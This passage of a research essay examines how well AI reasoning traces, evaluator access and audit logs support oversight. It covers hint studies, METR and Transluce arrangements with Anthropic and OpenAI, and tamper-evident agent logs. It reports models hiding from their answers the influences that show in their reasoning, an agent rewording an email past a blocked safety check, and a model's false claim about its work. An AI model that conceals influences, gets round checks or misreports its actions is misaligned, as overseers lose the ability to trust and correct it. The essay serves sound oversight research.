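| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss the 55.4% of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint. These are 63% of the cases in which the reasoning mentioned it.

The share varied between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models that followed it mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 59% of the time. They mentioned using an earlier answer or leaked information much less often.

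These are counts of words, which don't prove that a model admitted to being influenced. Reasoning texts run to thousands of tokens, and some of the words Young searched for, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear there for other reasons. The search would also miss a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable".

Some models would also have answered wrongly without the hint. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-14B chose the option endorsed by a supposed expert on 112 questions, but it had answered only 48 of those correctly without the hint. The 55.4% is therefore a rough figure. Still, the share was above 80% for five of the twelve models, so it seems safe to say that answers often omit influences that appear in the reasoning.

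Young suspects that training causes this. If developers reward only a model's answers, the model may learn to keep anything that would look suspicious out of them, while its reasoning remains more open. The study didn't test this explanation.

### What the reasoning text leaves out

In nearly 12% of Young's cases, the hint appeared in neither text. Raw reasoning is the text a model writes before it answers, and it can be an incomplete or misleading account of the computation that produced the answer.

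One way to test reasoning text is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, showed other models a question and a target model's answer. These predictors then guessed how the target would answer a similar question, perhaps about an identical patient with a higher genetic risk of diabetes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared their accuracy with and without the target's reasoning:

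gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it provides a third of the gain needed to reach 100%. For three small open models, reasoning provided 30% to 38% of that gain. The maximum achievable was 64% to 73%, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The reasoning therefore provided roughly half of the achievable gain.

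When the change to the question led the target to change its answer, which is when a prediction would have been most useful, predictors did two to three points worse with the reasoning than without it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also trained the models to reason more briefly. This reduced the gain in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. One model originally based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose levels, and this was clear from its reasoning. After training, its predictions followed glucose much less reliably, but glucose still appeared in its reasoning as the main risk factor. An overseer who read a few of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect the change.

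The same training did little harm to a monitor's ability to tell whether a user's views or a biased remark had swayed an answer, except when the reasoning became very short. One sentence can be enough to reveal such an influence. Raw reasoning therefore seems better for detecting a particular influence than for predicting behaviour in new situations, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs to do both.

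### Who can see the reasoning

Overseers don't need the developer's permission to collect raw evidence from an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B, save the raw reasoning and record the activations. But someone who uses the same model through another company's service sees only what that company passes on.

The developer of a closed model decides whether others see the raw trace, a summary or nothing, and it can give evaluators more than it gives the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Since these companies can produce the raw text, any of them that shows customers less is choosing to do so.

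Access through a developer also depends on the developer's honesty. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, including monitoring their chains of thought. The basic technology for 15 of these methods is already in commercial use, but Ansari concludes that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. An uncooperative company could edit a trace before handing it over, and an evaluator without access to the company's systems might not be able to tell.

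### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators can reduce this dependence by working inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

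The terms are fairly generous. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, and it can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what Anthropic removed. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes these terms from the announcement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

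OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Its September principles for outside assessors had already included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

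Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an example of an agreed scope. For six weeks, Transluce staff will work on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and find out how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but AI safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. If Transluce sees everything within the programme's narrow scope, it may be able to judge whether OpenAI's evaluations are good, but a problem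 elsewhere in the company could still go unnoticed.

Both programmes offer more access than METR had in an earlier review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company may redact | Control over publication |
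|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report | Any part of the review | Anthropic could veto it |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and information from staff, much as employees do | Narrow categories set in advance | Anthropic has no veto |
| Assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

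### What greater access achieved

METR has used extensive internal data to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the results show both the value and the limits of access. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

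METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models at the time was low, but said the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion, because the hedge that pointed towards it appeared only in the private version.

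However, the public can't check most of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

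By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it had the right to remove any part. The two assessments covered different subjects, so this doesn't prove that deeper access leads to more redaction. But one would expect it to, since evaluators who see only a report learn less confidential information.

After a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to give it the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, acknowledged in a letter to the committee's chair that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An embedded evaluator gives the public an independent interpreter, which improves on the company's own account, but the committee still has to rely on an interpreter.

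### The case against wider access

A long record of raw evidence can overwhelm its reader, which is a good reason to write summaries. But its length doesn't justify withholding it, since an overseer with access to everything can still start with the summary.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information could help other developers progress faster. If so, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure.

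Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view, says readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie but shouldn't have to trust their scientific judgement. Published evidence lets outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress than company employees do, reach their own conclusions. It also lets them tell which evaluators are competent, so it is harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

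Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's published evidence, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share it privately. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence, which was that competitors might learn from it. The conflict is easier to resolve when the evidence concerns safety methods, such as how a company monitors its agents, because other companies could use it to reduce risk. It is hardest to resolve when the evidence concerns how much AI speeds up research, because good evidence about that may also show competitors how to achieve the speedup.

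Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

Wider access also creates more opportunities for leaks. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but fewer colleagues can then check the researchers' work.

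Finally, the raw evidence may be too ambiguous to help a reader who lacks context. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might have led many readers to misinterpret it with confidence. But ambiguity also makes the evaluator's judgement more important, which is a reason to let a few other experts see the evidence even if the public can't.

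### Designs between full access and a bare summary

An organisation can give readers a short report without cutting them off from the evidence. Three designs deal with different kinds of loss:

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotations linked to their source | Rewording of the quoted passage | The writer leaves out a crucial passage |
| Files passed by reference | Losses when each agent retells the last one's findings | The next agent reads only the description of the file |
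| A right to open any record | Dependence on the writer's selection | Nobody recorded the event, or nobody thinks to look |

A quotation is easy to check if it comes with a transcript number and a line number. Ordinary software can confirm that the words appear there, which catches invented quotations. This check doesn't show whether the writer chose the quotations fairly, but in a case like the true but misleading report on the malicious package, a link would let the reader scroll to the outputs the writer left out. Linked quotations would also suit the display that helped the DeepMind raters, which showed evidence without a verdict.

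*Passing by reference* means sending the location of a file instead of a description of its contents. Suppose an AI agent finds 40 suspicious transcripts. It could summarise them for a lead agent, which would summarise that summary for an executive. Alternatively, it could save the transcripts and send the lead agent a list of their locations, with a line about each. The lead agent opens the ones it needs, and software copies the relevant passages into the final report. No model rewrites those passages, so an "UNVERIFIED" label inside one of them would still appear in the report.

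This works only if the file contains raw evidence. A reference to a verbalizer's description preserves all of it, including any confabulated claims. The file should also identify the activation and the text around it, so that someone can test the description.

A right to open any record is the broadest of these designs, and it doesn't require publishing the records. A company could let a regulator request specific records and read them on the company's premises. But the right is of little use if the records are incomplete. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that one missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an agent broke a rule. If a rule requires a user's approval before an agent sends an email, a log with no field for approvals can't show whether the agent complied, even if it lists every email.

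In their longer example, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. It doesn't show that a safety check had blocked an earlier version, or that the agent had changed the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the email normally or found a way around the check.

Readers also need to know that nobody has altered the record. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection:

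- no protection, so that someone could change an entry without leaving a sign
- a log that only accepts additions
- a log in which each entry is linked to the one before by a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents, so that changing an old entry breaks the links after it
- a log with digital signatures that an outsider can verify

In one test, checking an agent's actions before they ran and keeping a tamper-evident record typically added 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit these protections. But they only preserve what the system recorded, including false statements such as the model's claim that it had used no macro.

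### Having access and using it

An overseer who receives all the relevant evidence may still misjudge it. In a study of security flaws, Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models the code, the target model's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. The jury rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Across three target models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The jury's verdicts on DeepSeek-14B's analyses matched the human verdicts 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

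In one case, the target model's explanation was that hidden null characters in a piece of text would cause a program to overflow its memory. The explanation was coherent, and all three jurors accepted it even though they had the code that refuted it. In that code, the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the first null character, so the overflow couldn't happen as described.

The task was difficult but possible. Two people who worked from the same material agreed moderately well, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. Requiring jurors to quote code for each part of a claimed flaw didn't solve the problem, because they then accepted almost nothing as correct. The jurors were GPT-5.4 and two weaker models, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better, which would improve the jury's use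 of the evidence but not its access to it.

The usefulness of access therefore depends partly on evaluators' skill. EconoTimes reported that when Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

People may also never open the evidence. None of these studies counted how often reviewers follow a link from a summary to its source, so it is hard to say how much protection links provide in practice. Suppose a report has 40 linked claims and the sources don't support two of them. A reader who opens four links at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two, and a reader who opens 20 has a 76% chance. Both figures assume that the reader recognises the mismatch, which seems optimistic given the jury's results.

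Organisations could collect the missing data with little effort, since the software that displays a report can record which links readers open and for how long. Opening a link doesn't prove that someone read the passage carefully, so organisations could also attach the wrong passage to a few claims in a test report and see whether readers notice.
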